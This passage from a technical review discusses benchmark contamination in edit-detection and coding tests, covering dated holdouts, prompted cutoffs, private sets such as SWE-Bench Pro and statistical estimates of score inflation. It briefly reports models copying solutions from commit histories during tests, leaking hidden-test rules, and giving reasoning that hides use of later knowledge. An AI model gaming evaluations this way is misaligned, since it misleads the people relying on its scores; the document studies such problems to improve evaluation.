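|---|---|---|
| Edit made before the cutoff | Both versions and the commentary | Memory can supply the verdict |
| Later edit to an old page | The old version | Memory of the page can help or mislead |
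| Later edit to a page created after the cutoff | Neither version, unless someone copied the text | Few items, and new pages differ from old ones |

Using only documents created after the cutoff narrows the range of edits in the test set. New Wikipedia articles often concern recent events, and their first edits mostly add material. A statute passed last year may have no amendments yet. New documents also contain older text, because legislatures reuse standard clauses and editors split long articles into shorter ones. A page's creation date therefore doesn't show that its text is new, and a search for earlier copies is still necessary.

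A test should include both kinds of later edit and report the scores for each separately. It could also show each pair in both orders. Changing "shall" to "may" is as material as changing "may" to "shall", so the detector should give the same verdict either way. If its verdicts depend on the order more often for old pages than for new ones, memorization of the old text is a likely cause.

### Choosing a safe date

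Developers' stated cutoffs can be wrong or incomplete. Using an effective cutoff instead is also risky, because it identifies the version that a model fits best, and the training data may contain later versions.

Some evaluators leave a margin between a model's stated training cutoff and the test data. *ResearchBench* (2025), which tests whether models can propose scientific hypotheses, uses papers from 2024. It repeated the test with only the papers published after July 2024, nine months after GPT-4o's stated cutoff, and got very similar results. A model's release date is a stricter limit than its stated cutoff, because a fixed version of a model cannot have been trained on text written after its release. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, seven months after its stated cutoff.

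Those months matter because developers keep training a model after pretraining. This post-training uses instructions, worked examples and feedback, some of it newer than the pretraining data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a check of post-training data against 30 benchmarks for exact copies, paraphrases and leaked answers. The 20,671 samples the developers removed were only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of the total.

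Not every developer removes such material successfully. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on tasks from Terminal-Bench, which grades a model's work with hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model stated a rule from the hidden tests that neither the instructions nor its earlier work had revealed. The older Kimi K3 did so on one task. An automated judge counted these cases, so some could be lucky guesses, but in one the model listed the exact vocal ranges a hidden test required for a choral piece. Revision pairs that were new to one version of a model may be in the post-training data of the next.

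The date of the edit can also be wrong for this purpose, because the new wording may be public before it becomes official.

| Edit | Date that the history usually shows | What may be public earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edit | When the editor saved it | A proposal on the talk page, or the source of the copied text |
| Code commit | When the programmer made or merged it | A pull request, or the same change in another copy of the project |
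| Security fix | When the advisory came out | The commit that fixed the flaw |
| Statutory amendment | When it took effect | The bill, a consultation draft and the explanatory notes |

Each item should therefore take the earliest date on which either the new wording or a description of the change was public. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) applies part of this rule to 25 security flaws disclosed in 2024, checking that both the disclosures and the commits fixing the flaws came after GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 cutoff. For the registrar's section, the date would be the day the bill was published, not the day the amendment took effect. If the bill was published before the cutoff, the model could have seen "shall" while every official copy of the statute still read "may".

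Recent edits also differ from older ones because language models now write some of them. If models do more routine rewording than human editors did, the share of cosmetic edits will rise, and a detector's accuracy can change even if its ability stays the same. A likelihood test could also falsely indicate exposure when the model under test, or a closely related one, wrote the new version. The tested model would assign that wording a high probability because of its style, even without having seen it in training. Comparing edits by known human authors with edits marked as machine-written would help, but many editors don't disclose that they used a model.

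### Holdouts from code repositories

Most published holdouts of code changes are small. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), which evaluates a system that repairs security flaws, used flaws fixed after GPT-4o-mini's release on July 18, 2024, and found only five that met its requirements. It concludes that leakage does not significantly affect the system, but five cases are too few to support that. With the 25 flaws in *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization*, each flaw still accounts for 4 percentage points of the score.

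*LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* has the largest holdout close to edit detection, with 300 commits dating from the model's release on December 26, 2024, onward. Accuracy on these commits was two to four points lower than on the older sets. The start date was a good choice, but the way the test items were built makes the comparison less clear. For each item, the researchers combined several real commits into one, and the model had to separate them again. These combinations are new even in the older sets, so the model could remember only the original commits, whose boundaries are the answer.

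The researchers also asked the model to reproduce exact commit histories. It failed, but that doesn't rule out weaker memory. Commit size could also explain the gap, since accuracy in the older sets tended to fall as the number of changed statements rose. If the newer commits are larger, scores on them would be lower even without contamination.

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) reports the opposite result. Szolnoki and Antal collected 30,637 Java methods (short units of code), including 5,281 with a known security flaw and 4,964 repaired versions. The detector classifies one method at a time as vulnerable or not, so the task is related to edit detection but easier to contaminate from one side. For each model, they divided the test items by the date the flaw entered the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. Flaws published up to the model's cutoff are "risky" and later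 ones are "clean". The table gives F1 scores for the four models they describe as the strongest.

| Model | Cutoff | All items | Clean items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |

Szolnoki and Antal write that all four did better on the clean items, but their figures show that DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse. They suggest that the risky items are harder, which would explain the generally higher scores on the clean items. If so, contamination could still have raised the risky scores without lifting them above the clean ones.

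The differences are also uncertain. Each model was tested on only 200 methods, and about 41% of the full test set is clean for Claude Sonnet 4. If the 200 have the same proportions as the full set, Claude's clean group contains roughly 80 methods, including only about 14 vulnerable ones, so a few different answers could reverse the result.

The "clean" group may also be contaminated. Programmers often fix a flaw before its CVE entry appears, so a model may have seen both the flawed and the repaired versions of a method in this group. Dividing the items by the date of the fix would remove some of these cases, but the flawed version would still be older than the fix, so a model may have seen it.

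Adapting *JavaVulBench* to edit detection would require restoring the commits that only reformat or restructure code. Szolnoki and Antal removed these commits because they add noise to a collection of security fixes, but they would form the cosmetic half of a detector test.

Even a large and carefully dated holdout would not measure inflation by itself, because scores on old and new items can differ for other reasons. For example, *Test of Time* (2025) tested GPT-4 on questions about events listed on Wikipedia and found a small drop after the cutoff, which became a gain when a model reworded the questions.

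### Telling a model to ignore what it learned later

Edits made after the training cutoff are scarce, so an evaluator might prefer to use older ones and tell the model to disregard everything it learned after a certain date. This instruction is called a prompted cutoff. If it worked, any dated edit could serve as a holdout item.

Telling a model that its knowledge ends at an earlier date works best when the question asks directly for the later fact. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models with three kinds of question. The models adjusted their answers to the earlier date in about 82.5% of questions on facts and 70% of questions on word meanings, but in only 19.2% of questions where the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic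 that delayed them. Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%.

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains the test closest to revision histories. It used two versions of the Wikipedia page for each of 630 topics, one from near a chosen date and the latest one. Models were asked for facts about the topic from before that date, and a fact counted as leaked if the later version supported it and the earlier one did not. GPT-4o's leakage rate was 12.5% when the prompt only set the date and 10.2% when it also explicitly forbade later information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 19.8% without the ban and 20.8% with it. These rates may be somewhat too high, because an old fact that editors added to the page only later would count as a leak.

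Prompted cutoffs are less effective when the cutoff is close to the event. Liu and colleagues asked for the exact dates of unpredictable events, such as disasters, while telling the model that the present was a week, a month or a year before the event. Even when explicitly told not to use later information, GPT-4o gave the right date in 38.0% of cases at one week, 9.5% at one month and 3.5% at one year. An evaluator of edits would usually want a cutoff just before the edit, where the instruction is least effective.

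A model's written reasoning can also appear to follow an instruction to ignore later information while its answers still benefit from that information. Li and colleagues gave nine models forecasting questions from two periods, one before all the models' cutoffs and one after, and told the models to use only information from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups. It closed 48% of the gap between the groups, yet more than 98% of the written reasoning on the older questions contained no reference to later events.

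The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions from after both cutoffs, which supports memory as the explanation. The remaining gap was also larger for reasoning models than for others (0.086 against 0.064), even though their written reasoning was slightly cleaner. This is compatible with their better results on the Olympics type of question, because there a model only has to choose the answer that fits the earlier date, while a probability forecast can reveal a smaller influence from memory.

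Better prompts help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff in a sentence, then recall relevant facts with their dates. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on a version of the indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because longer reasoning brought up later facts. On a separate set of historical events, the new prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%, so about one answer in ten still ignored the cutoff.

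In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie trained two open models to respect dates by rewarding them for citing only evidence from before each question's date. The share of claims that relied on later information fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. But this measure counts only claims that a model lists as evidence, so it cannot detect the unstated influence that Li and colleagues found. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

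A detector's task resembles the indirect questions more than the direct ones. The model isn't asked what the explanatory note on section 12 said, so the note could affect the verdict only through the model's memory. The model could answer MATERIAL because of the note without mentioning it in its reasoning. No one appears to have tested prompted cutoffs on edit detection, but results on related tasks give little reason to treat old edits as unseen because the prompt tells the model to forget them.

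## Private document histories and rewritten public ones

Evaluators can also avoid exposure by using unpublished documents. Companies keep revision histories much like the public ones, including code in private repositories, contract drafts exchanged with the other party, and revisions of internal policies. A temporal holdout rarely excludes both versions of a document and all commentary on the edit, but if a history really is private, a detector cannot have been trained on any of these, whatever the date of the edit.

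Private histories also contain edits that public ones lack. A published contract usually shows only the agreed text, but its drafts show every change. For example, a buyer's lawyer might replace "reasonable efforts" with "best efforts" and explain why in a margin comment that helps the evaluator label the edit.

### When a private document counts as unseen

A document that is private today may still be in a model's training data, so the evaluator has to rule out several routes.

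Private documents used to test detectors must have no public copy. US-listed companies have to file important contracts with the regulator, which publishes them online, and a startup may have released part of its code as open source. Searching the web and open training corpora for distinctive phrases from both versions of a document will find many of these copies.

The text of a private document must not come from a shared template. Lawyers often start from a standard form, so the first draft of a confidentiality agreement may nearly match thousands of public ones. The pretraining data may then include close matches to the old version but not the new one, as when a new amendment changes an old statute. Private repositories have the same problem when they contain copied open-source libraries. An evaluator can drop items whose old version closely matches public text, or report them separately.

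The last condition is that nobody has submitted the document to a model provider that trains on its users' inputs. But an employee may have pasted a draft into a chatbot, or a programmer's coding assistant may have read the whole repository. A company can look up the terms of its business accounts, but it can't easily find out what employees did on personal ones. Contracts archived before chatbots became common in late 2022 are safer in this respect, so older edits can be the better choice for private documents.

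### Keeping documents private during the test

Running the test can itself expose the documents. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can avoid this by running it on an offline computer. A commercial model normally runs on its provider's servers, so every prompt sends both versions of a passage to the provider. No-retention terms, under which the provider agrees to delete the prompts and not train on them, reduce the risk, but the evaluator has to trust the provider to follow them.

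The evaluator can let other researchers use the test by keeping it on a held-out server, running their detectors there and returning only the overall score. Returning a result for each item would let researchers work out the labels by changing their answers and resubmitting. The server hides the documents from the researchers, but if a detector depends on a hosted model, the server still has to send the documents to whoever hosts it.

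Evaluators can also limit reuse. Scale Labs, which runs leaderboards for the data company Scale AI, lists a model only if its developer has not seen the prompts before. The prompts are unlabeled, but a provider that kept them could hire annotators to label them. Scale's leaderboard for private code includes both OpenAI's GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's score is protected from contamination only if OpenAI did not keep or train on the earlier prompts.

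### The three sets of SWE-bench Pro

The main published example of a test with public and private parts is *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a code-repair benchmark of 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. Each problem is a revision pair made from two consecutive commits, but the model has to write the new version instead of judging the change. The model receives the old code and a description of what is needed, and hidden tests check its solution.

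| Set | Problems | Source | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Nothing |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | The problems and the scores |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startups' private repositories | The code and the problems |

The open-source repositories all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter companies from training on the code, but a licence can't block a crawler from copying it. The held-out set therefore remains open to derivative contamination, because the code behind its secret problems is public.

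OpenAI found rarer and milder contamination here than in SWE-bench Verified. The licences may be one reason, and the length of the fixes may be another. Deng and colleagues excluded changes of ten lines or fewer, and their average fix has 107 lines across four files. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines, and a model can reproduce such short fixes far more easily.

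In principle, the three sets could separate two kinds of exposure. A model that does better on the public set than on the held-out set may have trained on the published problems. One that does better on the held-out set than on the commercial set may have trained on the source repositories. But according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the held-out scores will not appear on the public leaderboards, so readers can compare only the public and commercial sets. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

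| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 23.3 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

These public scores come from runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per problem. Scale Labs' comparison uses scores from limited runs, which suggests the commercial runs had similar limits. When Scale allowed 250 steps and removed the cost limit, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public problems. That is about 34 points above its commercial score of 9.1%, but most of the difference is due to the limits.

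Newer models show a larger difference. In the software vendor Morph's September 2026 copy of Scale's commercial leaderboard, GPT-5.4 scored 43.4%, 15.7 points below its public score of 59.1%. For both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 at high effort, the odds of success (problems solved divided by problems not solved) were about 1.9 times as high on the public set as on the commercial set. The larger difference does not mean that contamination grew, because a constant difference in difficulty would produce both results. The same ratio of odds means more points when scores are near 50%.

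Some public scores also reflect copying during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. *Intern-S2-Preview*, a 2026 report on a scientific model, describes changing the test's software so that models could not read the answers in those histories. A private repository needs the same precaution, because a model with access to the history can find the answer there even if outsiders can't. For edit detection, the evaluator can supply only the two passages.

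### Why private scores may be lower

Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to the difficulty of companies' code. Scale Labs instead presents them as a more realistic measure of how models handle unseen code. The scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

The choice of repositories could account for much of the difference. In the public set, models solved fewer than 10% of the problems from some repositories, while the best models solved more than half of the problems from others. If the standard deviation between repositories is 15 points, then with 11 repositories in one set and 18 in the other, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 6 points. A difference of 5 or 10 points could then easily arise by chance.

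The wording of the problems also affects scores. Scale's staff added requirements to each problem, and without them GPT-5's public score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. If they wrote slightly less complete requirements for the startups' code, the commercial scores would be lower even without contamination.

In edit detection, wrong labels could also make the public score higher than the private one. Suppose a detector judges 90% of edits correctly. If 10% of the public labels are wrong, it agrees with 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If 20% of the private labels are wrong, perhaps because the annotators didn't know the business, it agrees with only 74%. The public score is 8 points higher even though the detector has memorized nothing. To reduce this risk, the same annotators should label both sets, mixed together and with the source hidden.

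Evaluators can remove some other differences by matching private items to public ones on length, domain and type of edit. Private contracts should be compared with published contracts instead of Wikipedia articles, and changes to a deadline with other changes to a deadline. If there are too few close matches, the evaluator can sort both sets into groups and compare scores within each group:

matched difference = Σ (group's share of the public set × (public score − private score in that group))

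Suppose a detector scores 90% on short passages and 60% on long ones, whether they are public or private. If 80% of the public passages are short but only 40% of the private ones are, it scores 84% on the public set and 72% on the private set. Matching the passages by length reduces the difference from 12 points to zero.

Deng and colleagues' public results show why length and domain belong on the list. Success rates fell sharply as fixes involved more files, and varied between programming languages. They published these breakdowns only for the public set, to avoid leaking information about the commercial one, so outsiders can't calculate a matched difference between the two sets.

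Even well-matched documents differ in drafting quality or available context. For example, a contract clause may depend on a schedule that the evaluator wasn't allowed to share. A matched difference is therefore better evidence of inflation than a raw one, but it is not a measurement of inflation.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes in a test. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public problems. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious problems for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined the problems and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers examined each problem, and 249 were judged broken, or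 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public set is broken.

Some tests demanded details that the description never mentioned, and others let incomplete solutions pass. Some descriptions left out necessary information or pointed to the wrong behaviour. A separate audit, included in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the problems unsolvable. The discussion's author says that some tests require the exact class names the original programmers chose, which a model would have to guess or remember.

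Faults like these can therefore increase contamination's effect on the score. The best model in OpenAI's account passed 80.3% of the public problems. Even if it passed every sound problem and every one whose tests were too lenient, those would make up only 75–77% of the set, depending on which review is right. So it must also have passed at least 4–5% of the problems despite other serious faults, by guessing, by following the project's conventions or from memory. An edit-detection item is faulty in the same way if the verdict depends on a definition that the prompt omits, because a detector that has memorized the explanatory note can answer it when a careful reader can't.

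Fixing or removing faulty items doesn't keep a public test useful indefinitely. Scale Labs now lists a second version of SWE-bench Pro, on which Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the problems. When a model solves nearly everything, contamination can barely raise its score, so a small difference from a control score no longer means the model has memorized little.

Outsiders could audit the public problems because anyone can download them, but they can't audit the 276 commercial ones, which Scale says it cannot release for legal reasons. The commercial set may have at least as many faults as the public one.

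A test's owner can allow some outside checking by releasing part of the test. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a test in which models build 17 web products. Eight are public, along with the grading software, and nine are held out. Outsiders can look for faults in the public part and in the grader, but this reveals little about the hidden part if it differs from the public one. Dividing the items at random would make the public part a fair sample of the whole test.

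The owner of a private test set can also let a few auditors read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If they check 100 items from a large set and find 30 faulty, the true share of faulty items is probably between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. If the owner publishes a hash of the test file before testing any model, auditors can later confirm that nobody changed the items after seeing the scores.

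The case for secrecy is stronger for documents whose owners would never allow publication. For other material, OpenAI recommends password-protecting test files and adding canary strings, which are unusual character sequences that mark a file for exclusion from training. These precautions do not prevent derivative contamination.

### Rewriting public histories

Evaluators without access to private documents can alter public ones to make a detector's memory of them less useful. The three main methods remove different kinds of exposure, and each can make a label wrong.

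| Method | Exposure it removes | Exposure it leaves | Risk to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming identifiers | Names that could trigger recall | The rest of the wording, the structure and commentary that matches them | The name may be part of the edit |
| Paraphrasing both versions | The exact wording of each version | The content and the commentary | The new wording may add or remove a difference in meaning |
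| Inserting a new edit | The new version and commentary on it | The old version | The edit may not have the effect its writer intended |

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the first method in *LLM4Vuln*, which tests whether models can find security flaws. They had GPT-4.1 rename the functions and variables and rewrite the comments, but left the code statements unchanged. For Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, they tested six models on the original and renamed versions of 51 flawed functions and 51 sound ones, from projects audited after July 2023.

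Without extra reference material, the average F1 score changed by no more than 1.4 points in any of four settings, and in two it was slightly higher on the renamed code. GPT-4.1's score fell by 3.9 to 6.6 points in three settings and stayed the same in the fourth. Its training data ran to June 2024, so it could have included the code or the audit reports. But each drop came mainly from GPT-4.1 identifying three fewer flawed functions per run, and Llama 3 8B, whose training data ended in March 2023, before the audits, also identified three fewer in one setting. Renaming can therefore probably lower a score by that much even when a model has no memory of the code.

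The small average change doesn't rule out contamination either. A model could still recognize the unchanged statements, and it could also match them to a memorized audit report, since these reports usually explain the faulty logic as well as name the function.

As with masked section numbers, the evaluator has to apply the same new names to both versions without erasing edits that are themselves renamings. Renaming a variable that only one function uses is cosmetic, but renaming a function that other companies' programs call is material, because those programs will stop working. Similarly, replacing "registrar" with "commissioner" throughout is harmless only if no other part of the law gives the commissioner different powers.

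Paraphrasing changes more of the text. The registrar's section could become "The registrar has the power to turn down an unsigned application" before the edit and "The registrar must turn down an unsigned application" after it. This hides the original wording but not the rule, so a detector that has memorized the change to mandatory refusal can still use it.

A paraphrase can also make a material edit disappear. For example, a careless paraphrase of the German tenancy law might render both "in writing" and "text form" as "in writing". If the edit is cosmetic, paraphrasing each version separately can introduce a difference in meaning that the original didn't have. Paraphrasing the shared text once and then applying the original edit to it preserves the label more reliably, but keeps the changed words, which the model may have memorized.

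The third method is to insert a new edit into an old document, as Blair-Stanek and colleagues did with the U.S. Code. Because the amendment never happened, no explanatory note describes it, which removes the commentary that most directly reveals the answer. But the model may still have memorized the old text and rely on it instead of the new one. The evaluator should also check that the invented edit doesn't match a real one. For example, changing "may" to "shall" in the registrar's section would reproduce the actual amendment, and all the existing commentary on it would apply.

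The person who writes an edit knows what it is meant to do, but its effect depends on the rest of the document. If section 15 already requires the registrar to refuse unsigned applications, changing "may" to "shall" in section 12 might make no practical difference. Someone therefore has to read the whole act before labelling the pair.

Invented edits can also differ from real ones. Schuster and colleagues' classifier did far worse on real Wikipedia revisions than on artificially altered sentences. One remedy is to copy the form of a real edit from one document into another, such as moving a change of deadline from one statute to another. The evaluator needs to make both cosmetic and material edits by the same process, or the detector may learn to recognize which edits are artificial.

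Rewritten items have a practical advantage over private documents because evaluators can publish their method and old items without breaking a confidentiality agreement. They can then generate new items for each test, so outsiders can check how the labels were made while the current set stays secret.

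## Estimating inflation from dates and comparison models

When test items have dates, evaluators often compare a model's score on items from before its training cutoff with its score on later ones:

gap = score before the cutoff − score after the cutoff

Higher scores on earlier items than on later ones look like inflation, because the model can have memorized only the earlier items. Recent papers have made this comparison on several benchmarks, with conflicting results.

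*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on cases from online medical communities, and 84% of the models scored lower on cases dated after their cutoff. In their abstract, Yan and colleagues treat this as confirmation of a widespread contamination risk, but they also report that giving the models retrieved medical information recovered much of the loss. Some models may therefore have done worse because they lacked recent medical knowledge, not because they had memorized the older cases.

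In *ORQA*, Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) found the opposite on questions about professional rules and standards. Of 15 models, 14 did at least as well on questions whose source was newer than their cutoff as on questions with older sources. But the dates are rough, because Krishnan and colleagues inferred 86 items' dates from web addresses, dated 133 by website alone, and could not date the other 261. The comparison is therefore partly between publishers. GPT-5.4's score on newer sources, 77.8%, is based on only three questions.

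A third benchmark shows almost no difference. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions about long online discussions. The models averaged 43.6% on Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 and 44.9% on Hacker News threads from early 2026. The two sites host different kinds of discussion, so harder questions about the older threads could have hidden a benefit from memory. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't rule out contamination.

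### Why the gap does not measure inflation

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie proved that scores and dates alone cannot show how much memory inflated a score. A model's score also depends on its skill and its legitimate knowledge of the period. Training data covers recent periods more densely, and a model's knowledge becomes outdated after the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge and memorized answers can therefore both raise scores on items from before the cutoff.

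The proof divides a model's average error into two parts:

m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g)

Here g is the time from the cutoff to the item's date, so it is negative for items dated before the cutoff. The symbol m is the observed error, m₀ is the error the model would make using only legitimate knowledge, and L is the reduction in error due to memory. Zhang and Stadie assume only that L is zero after the cutoff and never negative before it. They allow m₀ to change over time in any way.

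After the cutoff, m equals m₀, so the evaluator can observe the honest error directly. Before the cutoff, the evaluator sees only the difference between m₀ and L. Any honest error between the observed error and the maximum of 1 fits the data equally well, so the average inflation can lie anywhere in this range:

0 ≤ inflation ≤ 1 − average observed error before the cutoff

Suppose a detector classifies 86% of earlier edits correctly. Its inflation could be anything from 0 to 86 percentage points. Testing more edits would make the 86% estimate more precise but would not narrow this range. If memory can also cause errors, the range extends down to −14 points, because the detector might have classified every edit correctly without exposure.

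The range includes the implausible case that a detector scoring 86% would score zero without memorization, because the proof assumes nothing about how performance without memorization changes over time. Narrowing the range requires outside information, such as a second model or a reason to expect this performance to change smoothly.

For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a test is uncontaminated. Suppose a detector scores 80% on both groups of edits. Memory may not have helped it, or the earlier edits may be harder and memory may have raised its score on them from 74% to 80%. The flat or rising results in *ORQA* and *LongSocialBench* could have either explanation.

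A gap can also appear without any memory. Zhang and Stadie tested five models on yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. They used only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized them. They scored each forecast against the crowd's:

score = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (model forecast − outcome)²

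The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a positive score means the model's forecast was more accurate than the crowd's. For example, if the crowd gave an event a 60% chance, the model gave it 71% and it happened, the score is 0.160 − 0.084 = 0.076.

Zhang and Stadie then split each model's questions at their median date and subtracted the later half's average score from the earlier half's. For GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, the gap was between 0.044 and 0.061, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. An evaluator using the common check would have suspected all four of contamination.

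The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017. It also had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, every gap fell to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was statistically significant. The original gaps had depended on the length of the period, not on the model. Zhang and Stadie attribute them to legitimate recent knowledge. Changes in the mix of questions over the longer periods could also have contributed, but memorized outcomes could not have done so.

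### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

One way to separate memory from recent knowledge is to look only at items dated close to the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, but a model can't memorize something that happened after its training data ended. An abrupt rise in error at the cutoff therefore points to memory:

J = error just after the cutoff − error just before the cutoff

Comparing a detector's error on items dated just before and just after the training cutoff is a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that the stated cutoff is correct, that the items on either side are comparable, and that the error would change smoothly across the cutoff without contamination.

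J estimates inflation only for items dated just before the cutoff. Extending the estimate to older items requires fitting a curve to the scores after the cutoff and projecting that curve backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this for a version of GPT-4o on programming problems. The implied correction ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points depending on the curve and the period they used, so they reported only the jump.

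The jump can also underestimate inflation. Text about the last events before a cutoff has had little time to enter the training data, so a model may have memorized them less well than older events. Other outcomes are nearly certain before they happen, such as an election with decisive polls, so the model can predict them from text it was legitimately trained on. Memorized answers can also change how a model responds to items outside its training data, which can make the jump larger or smaller.

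### Subtracting a control model's change

A control model offers another way to account for legitimate knowledge and changes in difficulty. The evaluator measures how much the control's score changes between the two periods and subtracts that from the target's change, a method called difference-in-differences:

inflation = (target before − target after) − (control before − control after)

adjusted earlier score = measured earlier score − inflation

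The following example is invented. Both models judge the same revision pairs, half from before the target's cutoff and half from after it.

| | Earlier edits | Later edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target detector | 86% | 78% | 8 points |
| Control model | 75% | 71% | 4 points |
| Estimated inflation | | | 4 points |
| Adjusted target score | 82% | 78% | 4 points |

The control has memorized none of the edits, so its 4-point fall must have other causes, such as harder edits or unfamiliar subjects. If those causes affect the target equally, they explain 4 points of the target's 8-point fall, and memorization explains the other 4. Without exposure, the target would therefore have scored an estimated 82% on the earlier edits.

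The control doesn't have to be as accurate as the target, because the calculation uses only changes in scores. But it must have had no exposure to the test items, and its score must change between periods by the same amount as the target's would have without exposure. The evaluator also has to give both periods the same mix of items, for example by weighting short and long edits equally in each.

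A weak control can fail the second condition. Suppose the control in the example were an old model that scored 55% on earlier edits and 54% on later ones. It is nearly guessing, so its score can't fall much when the edits get harder. Because the control dropped only 1 point, the estimated inflation would rise to 7 points and the adjusted score would fall to 79%, although the target had not changed.

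Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this problem with real models. Their estimate for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on forecasting questions was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same thing happened with programming problems. GPT-4-0613 was trained before the problems were published, but using it as the control gave very large estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 percentage points for versions of GPT-4o. Its scores over time correlated only weakly with theirs (0.36 to 0.39).

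The estimate of inflation will be too low if the control's score falls more than the target's on later items for reasons unrelated to contamination, or if the control has memorized some of the earlier items. An unexposed control normally needs a training cutoff before the earliest test item, but models that old are often too weak to match the target.

If the evaluator only needs to measure the jump at the target model's cutoff, a newer control model may be suitable. If the control's cutoff is later than every test item, its exposure to the items shouldn't change abruptly at the target's cutoff. This comparison doesn't measure inflation on much older items.

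To avoid picking a control that gave the result they wanted, Zhang and Stadie chose GPT-5 before calculating any adjusted estimates. On questions from after July 2025, GPT-5's results resembled Qwen3.5's more closely than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. But GPT-5 failed a later check, because Qwen3.5's score relative to GPT-5's fell by about 0.015 a month in a period when neither model could have memorized the outcomes. The average dates of the earlier and later questions were 9.5 months apart, so a steady drift at that rate would add about 0.14 to the estimate, seven times the 0.020 they found. Zhang and Stadie don't correct for this, because they measured the drift months after the boundary. They conclude only that the mismatch probably made inflation look larger than it was.

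### Jumps on programming problems

The clearest jumps come from LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems labeled with their contest dates. For each model, Zhang and Stadie compared the share of solutions that passed all tests on problems published in the 160 days before its cutoff with the share on problems published in the 160 days after. They then subtracted the difference between the same two periods for newer models, whose cutoffs came after the last problem.

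GPT-4o showed a jump of 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed one of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a statistically significant jump at the other dates tested. For GPT-4o, no date more than a month from its cutoff gave a larger estimate, which is hard to explain by a gradual change in difficulty.

Claude's result is less secure. After Zhang and Stadie adjusted for problem difficulty, Claude's estimate fell to 7.9 points and its confidence interval included zero, while GPT-4o's estimate stayed at 8.9 points. However, GPT-4o's jump was significant only with windows of at least 160 days on each side. Over a period that long, a gradual change that the controls don't share can also look like a jump.

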